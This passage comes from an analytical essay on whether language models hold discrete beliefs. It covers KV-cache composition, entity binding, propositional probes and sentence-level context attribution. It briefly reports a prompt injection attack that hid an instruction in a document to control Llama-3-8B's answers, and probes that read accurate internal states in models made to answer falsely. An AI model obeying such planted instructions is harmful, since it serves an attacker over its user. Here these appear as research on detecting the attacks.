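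In one example, Yao and colleagues gave a model two passages with the career statistics of Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo and asked how many more World Cup goals Messi had scored. When the keys and values for each passage were computed separately, the model's response was rambling and did not contain the answer. Their system, CacheBlend, compares new keys and values with the saved ones in the first layer, picks the tokens that differ most, and recomputes fewer and fewer of them in the following layers. They found that recomputing 10–20% of the tokens was enough, and set the default at 15%. In tests with three models, CacheBlend scored within 0.03 of full processing on 0-to-1 scales. Joining the caches without recomputing any tokens scored 0.15 to 0.35 lower than CacheBlend.

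Later tests were less favourable to CacheBlend. *KVLink* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new method that trains the model to use separately processed passages and adds a few "link tokens" after each one. The system computes these tokens afresh for every prompt, and they can draw on all the passages before them. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of questions.

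| Method | What the system recomputes in the passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caches joined, positions corrected | nothing | 24.7% | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| CacheBlend | 18% of tokens | 42.6% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| KVLink, training only | nothing | 62.1% | 65.9% | 28.8% |
| KVLink, five link tokens per passage | link tokens only | 64.4% | 69.5% | 35.8% |
| Passages processed together, original model | everything | 69.4% | 69.3% | 34.8% |
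| Passages processed together, after the same training | everything | 69.7% | 74.3% | 41.5% |

*SIFT* likewise reports that CacheBlend's accuracy fell by as much as 73% on HotpotQA with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Both papers promote methods that compete with CacheBlend, and Yang and colleagues also used much smaller models than the 7- to 70-billion-parameter ones on which CacheBlend had done well. The share of tokens that must be recomputed probably varies from case to case. *CacheWeave* (2026) still divides the remedies into recomputing selected tokens and training the model for separate passages. It describes the loss without either remedy as substantial when a task requires reasoning across passages.

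The "training only" row matters most for discreteness. In that version, each passage's entries don't depend on the other passages, so deleting a passage from the cache leaves the rest exactly as if it had never been there. The model still scored 62.1% on Natural Questions, against 69.7% for the equally trained model that processed everything together. The gap was wider on MuSiQue, where one step of reasoning depends on the result of another, at 28.8% against 41.5%. Passages can therefore be stored separately inside the cache, but this lowers accuracy, most of all when facts have to be combined. A sentence's entries can still depend on other sentences in the same passage, and once the model has processed a question, the question's own entries draw on every passage.

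### Text compressed into trained vectors

A system can also work without most of the text. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models to compress a prompt into a few special tokens by changing which tokens attention could reach. They compressed prompts up to 26-fold and cut computation by up to 40%, with what they describe as minimal loss of quality.

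*Cartridges* (2025) does something similar with long documents, replacing them with trained cache vectors. Some of its instructions for generating questions ask for questions about a name, date or number in the document. Others ask for questions that a stored quotation alone could not answer, because they combine a fact from the document with one from outside it. For example, a question might ask who is married to a chief executive mentioned in the document.

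But these vectors resemble Network A more than a file of notes. Training adjusts them together without assigning each sentence its own vector, so there is no entry to delete if one sentence turns out to be false. The obvious remedy is to correct the document and train again. People also cannot read the vectors directly. *Say More with Less* (2024) partly solves this problem by using a language model's decoder, which produces text, to turn compressed vectors back into words. Giving those words to other models in place of the original prompts improved their accuracy, so the vectors do contain usable content. However, the decoded text rewords the parts that proved useful and need not match the original sentence by sentence.

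### Whether the text or the activations are the state

If Henry's assistant believes that the keys are in the refrigerator, the vehicle of that belief (the state that carries its content) could be either the typed sentence or the activations computed from it.

The argument for counting the sentence, rather than the cache, as the stored belief is that Ramsey and colleagues require a belief to last, and the text can outlast the cache. A service can delete the cache overnight, keep the conversation as text, and rebuild the cache the next morning by running the same model on that text.

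The case for treating the activations as the representation is that nothing else acts on the answer. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged. A vehicle must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the vehicle changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given the content. Henry's sentence meets the first condition, but once the network has processed it, editing it doesn't change the answer unless the software also updates the cache. Li showed with the transplanted entries that editing the cache changes the answer even when the text stays the same.

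A defender of the text could reply that a well-run system reprocesses the text after every edit, so that the sentence does control the answer. That is true, but it makes the sentence an earlier cause, which is not enough. A newspaper report may lead Henry to believe that the trains are on strike without the report being his belief. (Whether a record that he keeps and consults could be part of his mind is a separate dispute.)

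The argument from rebuilding also has a gap, because two systems can have the same text in the window but different caches. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains models to summarise each block of their written reasoning and then hides the block. The cache entries for a summary still carry information from the hidden block, because the network computed them while the block was visible. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the summaries remained in the window. Rebuilding the cache from the visible text would lose the same information. With *Leyline* (2026), a system for editing the caches of AI agents, a developer can either splice the cache in place, which takes little compute, or reprocess the text to make the model forget.

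A single sentence is clearly easier to remove from the text than from the activations, provided that the system reprocesses the remaining text. To remove a sentence's influence exactly from an ordinary model's standard cache, the system has to go back to the text and recompute the later entries. If a model was trained on separately processed passages, the system can remove a passage directly from the activations.

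Text is also easier to read than activations, though some information can be read from activations. Zhou and colleagues tried to tell from the cache whether a later record replaced the value in an earlier one. Comparing the saved values directly gave scores of 0.454 to 0.493, where guessing would give 0.5. On a separate test, a classifier trained on the keys and values of Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.862 when the model had processed the two records together, but only 0.514 when it had processed them apart. The relation became readable only because the model had combined information from the two records. Reading information from the activations does not show that the model uses it, so Li's transplants are better evidence than a classifier alone.

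The activations may also hold information that is not stated in the text. In Li's example, the prompt contains a rule and a status but no sentence that refuses the cancellation. The later entries nevertheless carried that decision, and the model acted on it. If a belief is the state that leads to the answer, the relevant belief here is the decision to refuse, which is not written in the prompt.

Systems that hold the same sentence as text have something obvious in common, unlike Networks A and B. The sentence "The keys are in the refrigerator" may appear as the same text in thousands of conversations, but its activations depend on what came before it. A believer needs some of that dependence. If Henry had first typed "Last night I had a strange dream", the sentence about the keys would consist of the same tokens, but an assistant that took it as a report of where the keys are would have misread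 him. The difference between the dream and the report therefore has to show up somewhere in the system other than in that sentence's tokens.

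## How models bind and look up facts stated in context

Suppose the context is "Ann lives in Paris. Bo lives in Rome." To answer "Where does Bo live?", a model has to keep track of which person goes with which city. Activations for the two people and two cities aren't enough, because the model would need the same ones if Ann lived in Rome and Bo in Paris. Word order conveys the pairing in the text, and once the network has processed the words, its activations have to encode it. The weights can't, since the user may have just made Ann up. Researchers call this the binding problem. A network might solve it in a way as tangled as Network A, or with parts that researchers can change one at a time.

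### Labels that mark a pair

According to Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, the network adds a label to each name and to whatever goes with it:

activations at "Ann" = f(Ann) + b₁  activations at "Paris" = g(Paris) + c₁

activations at "Bo" = f(Bo) + b₂  activations at "Rome" = g(Rome) + c₂

Here f and g depend only on the word, while b and c depend only on which pair the word belongs to. The label for the second pair contains no information about Rome, but the network can find Bo's city by matching the city's label to his.

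Feng and Steinhardt's main test used short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. When asked for Bob's city, the model should answer "Bangkok", which requires the pairing from the context and the capital's name from training. They estimated the difference between the two people's labels by averaging over many texts with different names, so that the names' contributions cancelled out. They then added this difference to one person's activations and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the labels.

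In LLaMA-30b, swapping the people's labels reversed the answers almost completely. Accuracy on the original facts fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 1% for the second. Swapping the countries' labels had nearly the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

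Another experiment tests discreteness more directly because it changes only one fact. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for France with those for a country from a different text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. When they also replaced the activations for Alice's name, a question about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidate cities, much as if the text had never mentioned her.

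They did all this without recomputing the activations of the words that followed. But in Li's experiment with the cancelled order, updating the status alone had almost no effect, because later entries already held the decision. The results probably differ because answering a question about Alice's city requires looking up one stated pairing, while the cancellation required the model to combine a status with a rule.

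The labels are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased them from texts about three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, and added labels estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47% with labels from a task with longer biographical descriptions, compared with 88% with the original task's own labels. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, LLaMA and Pythia, and swaps worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound facts in a different way.

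Mixtures of labels also worked as labels if they were far enough apart. When two labels were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. Numbered folders don't have this problem, since folder 19 is no easier to mistake for folder 20 than for folder 1.

### Reading propositions from activations

If activations keep pairs apart in this way, we should be able to read the pairs back out. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already trained classifiers, or probes, to identify facts such as the colour and amount of liquid in a beaker. Choosing from a list of possible states becomes impractical when there are many possible propositions, so Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built propositions from parts in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024).

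The researchers used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. One probe detects names, and three others detect countries, jobs and foods. To match names with attributes, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that carries the labels linking them. They erased the labels of two people, so that the model could only guess, and then worked out which changes to a name and an attribute would restore the right answer. Swapping activations along 50 of the 5,120 directions was enough to exchange two people's attributes, even in texts with three people, although the researchers had found those directions using texts with only two. The final step pairs each country, job or food with the name whose label matches best.

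The table compares the probes with simply asking the model. "All six" is the share of texts for which the method got all six propositions right and added no others. "Overlap" is the number of propositions on both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

| Text | Asking: all six | Probes: all six | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
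| Simple template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish, after the same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Story in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

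The researchers trained the probes only on the simple template, so the 0.90 overlap on stories is impressive. They conclude that a model can accurately represent what a text says while giving false answers about it.

One weakness is that the probes don't detect the relation. They detect a country near a matching name and output that the person lives there, because these texts mention countries only as places where people live. If the text said that Greg fled Peru, the method could only output that he lives in Peru. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so interpreting it requires identifying the whole proposition. It also requires identifying the attitude, since the same proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition.

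*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) examines texts with several sentences and relations, and finds that activations carry one index for the entity and another for the relation. Together the indices identify a cell, like a row and column in a spreadsheet, where the model finds the answer. Linear probes can read both indices. The activations therefore encode the relation as well as the entity, but this doesn't establish what attitude the model takes toward the proposition.

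### What a successful probe establishes

A probe tests the first of the two conditions for representation that Millière and Buckner describe, which is that the state carries information about what it is supposed to represent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information as the drop in uncertainty about one variable, X, when one learns another, Y:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

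H(X) is the uncertainty about X before observing Y, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Ann lives in one of the two cities and Bo in the other, and both pairings are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about who lives where. Activations carry one bit about the pairing if they always reveal it, and none if they are unrelated to it.

But things can carry information that nobody uses. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, though nobody navigating with the map uses it to learn about ink. On Yetman's account, a state represents a thing if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour to do with the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

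The labels also meet Millière and Buckner's second condition, that the system uses the information, because swapping the labels swaps the answers. There is weaker evidence that the model uses the complete list of propositions that the probes return. The probes could recover six correct propositions from the activations even if the model used only one of them, or got its answer from another copy of the same information.

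The misled models make this difficult to judge. The accurate content in their activations may have gone unused while something else produced the false answers, or the models may have used it to work out what to avoid. Yetman's account allows for the second possibility, since someone who reliably gets lost by reading a map upside down is still using the map. Swapping the labels in a misled model could help decide between these. If the false answers changed to fit the new pairing, the model would be using the pairing even while answering falsely.

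A model's representation of the context can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two people's jobs and genders, sometimes against stereotype, and compared its answers with the job-gender pairings represented in its activations. The pairings were less biased than the answers but still biased, so some errors may come from binding the wrong gender to a job. For such errors, Millière and Buckner suggest correcting the internal state and checking whether the answer improves. If it does, that supports the view that the state had misrepresented the text. They add that a full account needs a standard of correctness, usually drawn from what training selected the state to do.

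A model may contain and use information that a probe fails to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with seven to nine billion parameters. In 5 of that study's 72 combinations of task and model, vectors steered the output even though three kinds of decoder had all failed to find the answer.

### Looking back for the answer

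The experiments so far show that labels matter, but not how a model gets from a question to the right word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model does this in stories where two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what a character believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B and 80 stories whose questions it had answered correctly.

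They propose that the network first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for Bob and his container to the word "beer", and those for Carla and hers to "coffee". When someone asks about Carla's belief about her own container, the network copies the relevant marks to the last token of the prompt and looks back for the drink with matching marks. This gives it only the drink's place in the order (second), which it uses to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

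To test this, the researchers ran another story in which Carla and her container came first and the drink was tea. They transplanted the last token's activations from that run into the original run. Transplants after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the token held the drink itself. Transplants between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The last token must have held something like "the first drink", and in the original story the first drink was beer. This is good evidence that the model uses this information, because the hypothesis predicted a specific wrong answer that copying the drink would not have produced.

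The researchers also changed what the characters could see. Without further information, Bob doesn't know what Carla's container holds, so the right answer is "unknown". If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee". Transplanting activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and transplanting those for the question and answer changed it from layer 31 onwards. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both were transplanted, so at that stage the information depends on a match between activations in two places. This is one way a sentence can change what follows from another sentence.

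A model that correctly tracks Bob's and Carla's beliefs in the story can keep what Bob thinks is in the container separate from what is actually in it. The model itself need not believe anything about coffee, because these beliefs belong to the characters.

In this account, information about each drink stays at the drink's own word until it is needed to answer a question. Two papers from 2026 provide similar evidence. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave each of two objects one colour in reality and another in a painting. At an object's own token, its colours were only slightly easier to read from the activations than the other object's colours, and this difference vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that models re-read a pairing from its source instead of holding it in a lasting slot. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026)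 used texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, the final token's activations did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

If Bo moves from Rome to Paris partway through the text, the model also has to update which city it pairs with Bo. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced this update to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, the pairing was clear in both the queries and the keys of those heads, but in Llama it was mainly in the keys.

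### Longer lists

Two people or two drinks are easy to tell apart by their order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked what happens with more of them. They studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and distinguished three ways of finding an answer. One of their texts pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They transplanted the last token's activations from the run with the question about Ann into the run with the question about Tim. Each kind of lookup then predicts a different answer:

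| Lookup | What the transplant carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (no transplant) | nothing | tea |
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann in it" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

Models sometimes need reflexive lookup because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" contain nothing about tea, so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching the name tokens for information about tea. It first has to get a pointer to Tim from "tea", and then use the pointer to fetch his name.

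With 20 groups in the list, positional lookup controlled the smallest Gemma model's answers at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them, and lexical and reflexive lookup had more influence. Many of the answers that none of the three predicted came from groups near the transplanted position, as if the model had looked up an approximate position. A model that combined all three kinds of lookup had 95% agreement with the language models' next-token probabilities, and it also worked on much longer texts with other material between the groups.

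This helps to explain why earlier studies found such a simple mechanism. Prakash and colleagues used two characters, and most of Feng and Steinhardt's tests used two people. With three people, the propositional probes' measure of matching labels did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The mix of lookup methods may also vary between prompts, so *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) measures how often a model relies on each one.

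### Whether these are discrete beliefs

Functional discreteness requires being able to change one fact without disturbing others, such as replacing France in Alice's sentence without affecting Bob's. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make this kind of change in Network A, but they conceded that finding a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. The labels look like part of such a code, although they cover only facts stated in the context, not what the model learned in training.

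The evidence comes from a narrow set of cases. The main test used single-token names and templated sentences, and it checked for side effects by testing whether the model still answered correctly about the other person. The common-sense standard is stricter. If Henry forgets about his keys, we would expect all his unrelated beliefs to stay the same, including those nobody thought to test.

A language model saves activations for every token, so it holds Ann's city and Bo's city together and can use one while the other is idle. Ramsey and colleagues' complaint that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time therefore doesn't apply here. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones, which are available but inactive, and suggests that a neural network would encode the first in activations and the second in weights. Saved pairings are activations,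 but while the system keeps them, they can stay unused until they are needed to answer a question, so they don't fit neatly into either group.

Causal separability is clearest in short texts. When someone asks about Bo and the network follows the match between his label and Rome's, there is a fact about which pairing it used. In the middle of a long list, positional lookup also favours neighbouring pairs, lexical and reflexive lookup favour particular pairs, and the model's probabilities reflect all three. Which pairing the model used may then be partly a matter of degree. That would be strange for Clouseau, who either used his belief about the hotel or didn't, but perhaps less strange for someone trying to remember who sat where at a large dinner.

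Millière and Buckner connect the findings on binding to a dilemma posed by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Either neural networks fail to explain how thought combines its parts systematically, or they explain it by implementing a system of symbols. If binding implements such a system, then Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument doesn't apply to it, because they exempted networks that merely implement stored sentences. Millière and Buckner think it remains open whether language models implement a symbol system. One reason to doubt it is that a network can't reliably tell pairs apart when their labels are too close together, whereas a symbol system keeps its twentieth pair as distinct as its first.

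## Testing whether one sentence in context caused an answer

The binding experiments can show which stated pairing a model looked up, but they require access to the model's activations and mostly use short, templated texts. A cruder test works on ordinary documents. Researchers delete, or ablate, a sentence, run the model again on the remaining text, and measure how much the probability of its original answer changes. Because the model reprocesses the remaining text, the key-value cache contains nothing computed from the deleted sentence.

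### Two grounds for one conclusion

Suppose the context contains the butler's story and the lines "The village hotel is closed for the season" and "The morning train no longer runs". Asked about the story, the model answers "The butler is lying." An experimenter then computes the probability of that answer with both lines, with each line alone and with neither. These figures are invented:

| Lines in context | Probability of "The butler is lying" |
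|---|---|
| Hotel and train | 0.90 |
| Train only | 0.88 |
| Hotel only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing the hotel line lowers the probability by 0.02, removing the train line lowers it by 0.03, and removing both lowers it by 0.70. Either line alone is enough to make the model nearly as confident as it was with both, which philosophers call overdetermination. Someone who removed only one line at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered much.

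Researchers can easily try all four combinations of two lines, but 98 sentences have 2⁹⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁹, so they have to work from a sample.

### Scoring many sentences at once

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the problem of context attribution, which is to find the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. Their method, also called ContextCite, starts by making random subsets of the sentences, keeping or dropping each sentence with probability 1/2. It runs the model on each subset and records the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a formula to the results:

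log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the subset and 0 if not, and d is the number of sentences. The coefficient wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is the logit of p rather than p itself because a sum of scores can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large coefficients, which leaves most sentences with a score of exactly zero.

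That penalty makes sense if only a few sentences matter. It also reduces the number of runs needed, which grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. To show that few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability at least twofold. By that measure, however, neither the hotel nor the train would count as relevant.

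ContextCite itself does better on this example. Fitting its formula to the four invented probabilities without the penalty gives the hotel line a score of 1.75 and the train line 1.84, with b at −0.62. Both scores are well above zero because half of the subsets that lack one line also lack the other.

The scores apply to the exact words of the answer. If removing a line makes the model more likely to write "He can't be telling the truth", the probability of "The butler is lying" falls even though the verdict is the same.

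### How well the scores predict real removals

One way to check the scores is to remove the k highest-scoring sentences and measure the drop in log-probability:

drop = log p(answer, full context) − log p(answer, context without the top k)

In Clouseau's example, the drop is 0.03 for the top line and 1.50 for both. Another check makes new random removals and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities, which measures how closely the two put the removals in the same order.

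Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both checks on news summaries and two sets of questions, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing sentences one at a time and adding up attention weights. The rank correlations were high for sentences but lower for single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more.

A more convincing check uses answers whose cause is already known. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document to control the model's answer. One such attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of those 91. It also found a cause nobody had planted. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, even without the attack text, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester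 who had set himself on fire.

Running the model 32 more times for every answer takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this with a method called AT2, which learns one coefficient for each attention head. A sentence's score is the sum of the attention it receives from each head, weighted by that head's coefficient. Training uses ablations on 2,000 examples and takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less time than a single run. AT2 did about as well as fitting a new formula to many ablations of each example. A plain average over the heads did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, so the amount of attention a sentence receives is not by itself a good measure of its influence.

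These methods can also miss a cause that works through the model's own earlier statement. Suppose a model reads that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source in the context for the second sentence, because it keeps the first sentence in place while testing the second. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to its sources and then tracing those sources to their own. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of true sources found with ContextCite from 41.6% to 85.7%.

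### Sentences that interact

ContextCite's formula adds up a separate effect for each source, so it can't represent cases where either of two sources is enough to produce the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to fail when many sources contain the same information, since the answer then changes only if all of them are removed.

A high rank correlation doesn't rule out this failure. Suppose the butler had instead said he came back by train or by bus, he couldn't remember which, and the context had one line about the trains not running and another about the buses not running. The model would need both lines to tell that his story is false. The table gives invented probabilities for this case next to the earlier ones, for a model that is already slightly suspicious of him.

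| Lines in context | Either line is enough (hotel, train) | Both lines are needed (bus, train) | Fitted formula, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.95 |
| Train only | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Other line only | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The formula is the same in both cases, with scores of 1.75 and 1.84. It ranks the four rows correctly both times, so the linear datamodeling score would be a perfect 1. But Clouseau can't tell from the scores whether he has two independent grounds or two halves of one ground.

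The two cases differ in their interaction, which is the logit with both lines plus the logit with neither, minus the logits with each line alone. It is −3.1 in the first case and +3.1 in the second. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to training images in *ProxySPEX*, where they call the first kind of interaction redundant and the second synergistic.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that includes combinations of inputs. For example, in the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately count "never" and "fails" as positive, though each is positive only when combined with the other. On three sets of tasks, including questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, SPEX was up to 20% better than separate scores at predicting the model's output after random removals. Butler and colleagues found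 a similar advantage with about a tenth as many runs. With more runs, the method with interactions kept improving after the separate scores had stopped. The gap suggests that sentences often don't contribute independently, but the researchers chose language tasks that require combining information, so interactions may matter less elsewhere.

Measuring single removals more accurately would not solve this problem. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of each single removal can be estimated with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the text. The proof assumes the model responds smoothly enough when parts of the context are partly suppressed. But even the exact values for Clouseau's two lines would be only 0.02 and 0.03.

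Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a repeated passage should not get extra credit. Their score measures how much a passage reveals about the output once the rest of the context is known. Two exact duplicates therefore both score zero, even if the answer depends entirely on their content. When two people give the same directions to a café, Sengupta and colleagues want to credit only the first person, but their formula credits neither if the directions are exact duplicates. Because the score measures only what is unique to each passage, it is useful for trimming a context but doesn't show which of two sufficient grounds the model used.

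Deleting a sentence can also change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. An experimenter who sees the answer change might attribute it to the missing fact about Charlie's home, when the actual cause was the change in who "He" refers to.

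### Irrelevant sentences, order and length

Irrelevant text in context often affects a model's answers. If the model used sentences as cleanly as common sense says people use beliefs, adding a line about the hotel's wallpaper would not affect its verdict on the butler. Each question in HotpotQA requires facts from two passages, which are supplied along with others that don't help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that models did substantially better when given only the two relevant passages.

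The earlier ContextCite experiments suggest one reason. After Llama-3-8B had answered a question, the researchers deleted all but the highest-scoring sentences from the context and asked again. On average the new answers were better, even though the remaining sentences had led to the original answers. The model must sometimes have used the right sentences the first time but misread them because of the surrounding text.

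This kind of pruning also shortens the context, which may itself help. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. The fall was similar when that information came immediately before the question, so its distance from the question can't be the whole explanation. Asking the models to recite the evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss. Newer models may lose less, but these results show that a model can fail to use a fact properly even when the fact is in its context and it can retrieve it.

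The order of text in the context also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on information that gets lost in the middle of long contexts and on a bias towards recent text. According to Sengupta and colleagues, reordering retrieved passages can also shift attribution scores unpredictably when the output stays the same. A change in scores may therefore not reflect a change in what caused the output.

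People also overlook things in thick files, so none of this shows that a language model lacks beliefs. But it does make small effects hard to interpret. Deleting the hotel line changes the probability by 0.02, but if deleting the wallpaper line did the same, nobody would call the wallpaper a reason for the verdict. A useful control is to replace the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length instead of deleting it, which changes the content without shortening the text.

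### Whether the cited source is the one used

One could also ask Clouseau why he suspects the butler. The equivalent for a language model is to have it cite its sources, as many search assistants do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. They note that researchers generally judge citations by whether they support the statement.

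A cited sentence can support an answer without having caused it. If the context says that Paris is the capital of France, that sentence supports the answer "Paris", but the model would probably have given the same answer from its training alone. ContextCite gives such a sentence a low score. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, the sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

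Checking whether the sentences that caused an answer also support it can help catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the sentences with the highest scores for one of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. Its replies were better at predicting whether the answer was correct than when it saw the whole context.

Developers can also base citations on ablation. *SelfCite* (2025) describes selecting citations with ContextCite's scores, and Liaw and colleagues mention work that improves a model's citations with rewards based on removing context. This should make citations better reflect what the answer depends on, but it doesn't help much with overdetermination. Suppose the model cites only the hotel line. Removing that line lowers the probability by 0.02, so it seems to have little effect. Removing the train line instead leaves the probability at 0.87,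 so the hotel line seems sufficient to explain the answer. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the model used the hotel line.

### Dependence and actual use

An experimenter can measure how much an answer depends on a sentence in the context window, alone or in combination with others. Ramsey and colleagues thought it senseless to ask which proposition Network A had used, but part of that question makes sense for a sentence in context. The sentence can be tested because it is part of the input, and one could also blank out part of Network A's input and watch its output change. Ramsey and colleagues could not isolate a proposition stored in the weights, and deleting text doesn't isolate one either.

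An answer's dependence on a sentence also doesn't show whether that sentence was active in the actual episode, because a sentence can be available but idle, like Alice's desire to send e-mail. The probabilities in Clouseau's case fit equally well whether the model used the sentence about the hotel and had the one about the train in reserve, or the other way round. They also fit a model that used both.

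Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from the run that produced the answer. AT2 uses attention weights from that run, but it learns how to combine them by predicting the effects of ablations, so its scores still estimate what would happen if a sentence were missing. While answering, the model can also attend to a later token that already holds a conclusion drawn from the hotel line, instead of to the line itself, as in Li's experiment with the cancelled order. Transplanting activations, as Prakash and colleagues did with the stories about drinks, would be better evidence if someone could design a case in which relying on the hotel and relying on the train would lead to different answers.

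A defender of machine beliefs could reply that it is also hard to identify which belief a person acted on. If failing to identify it ruled out belief, it would rule out Clouseau's beliefs too. Ramsey and colleagues describe no experiment that would show which belief he used, and nobody can rerun his evening without his belief about the hotel. Researchers can rerun a language model without a sentence as often as they like, so they have better evidence about the model than anyone has about Clouseau.

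This reply works against someone who demands proof of which ground was active in each case, but it does not establish that there is a fact about which ground was active in the model. In a semantic network, that fact would be which nodes became active. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the lookup of a stated pairing, which researchers have traced mainly in short texts that state the answer outright. To conclude that the butler is lying, the model has to combine his story with at least one other line, and it may draw on the two lines to different degrees. Common sense allows for this to some extent, since Clouseau could say that he was mainly thinking of the hotel.

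## Inference from facts in context compared with facts trained into weights

People expect beliefs to combine to produce new ones. Someone who hears that her dentist has moved across town should go to the new address and also realise that she needs to leave home earlier. So when researchers give a language model a new fact, they can test how many of the fact's consequences the model infers and whether any unrelated beliefs change.

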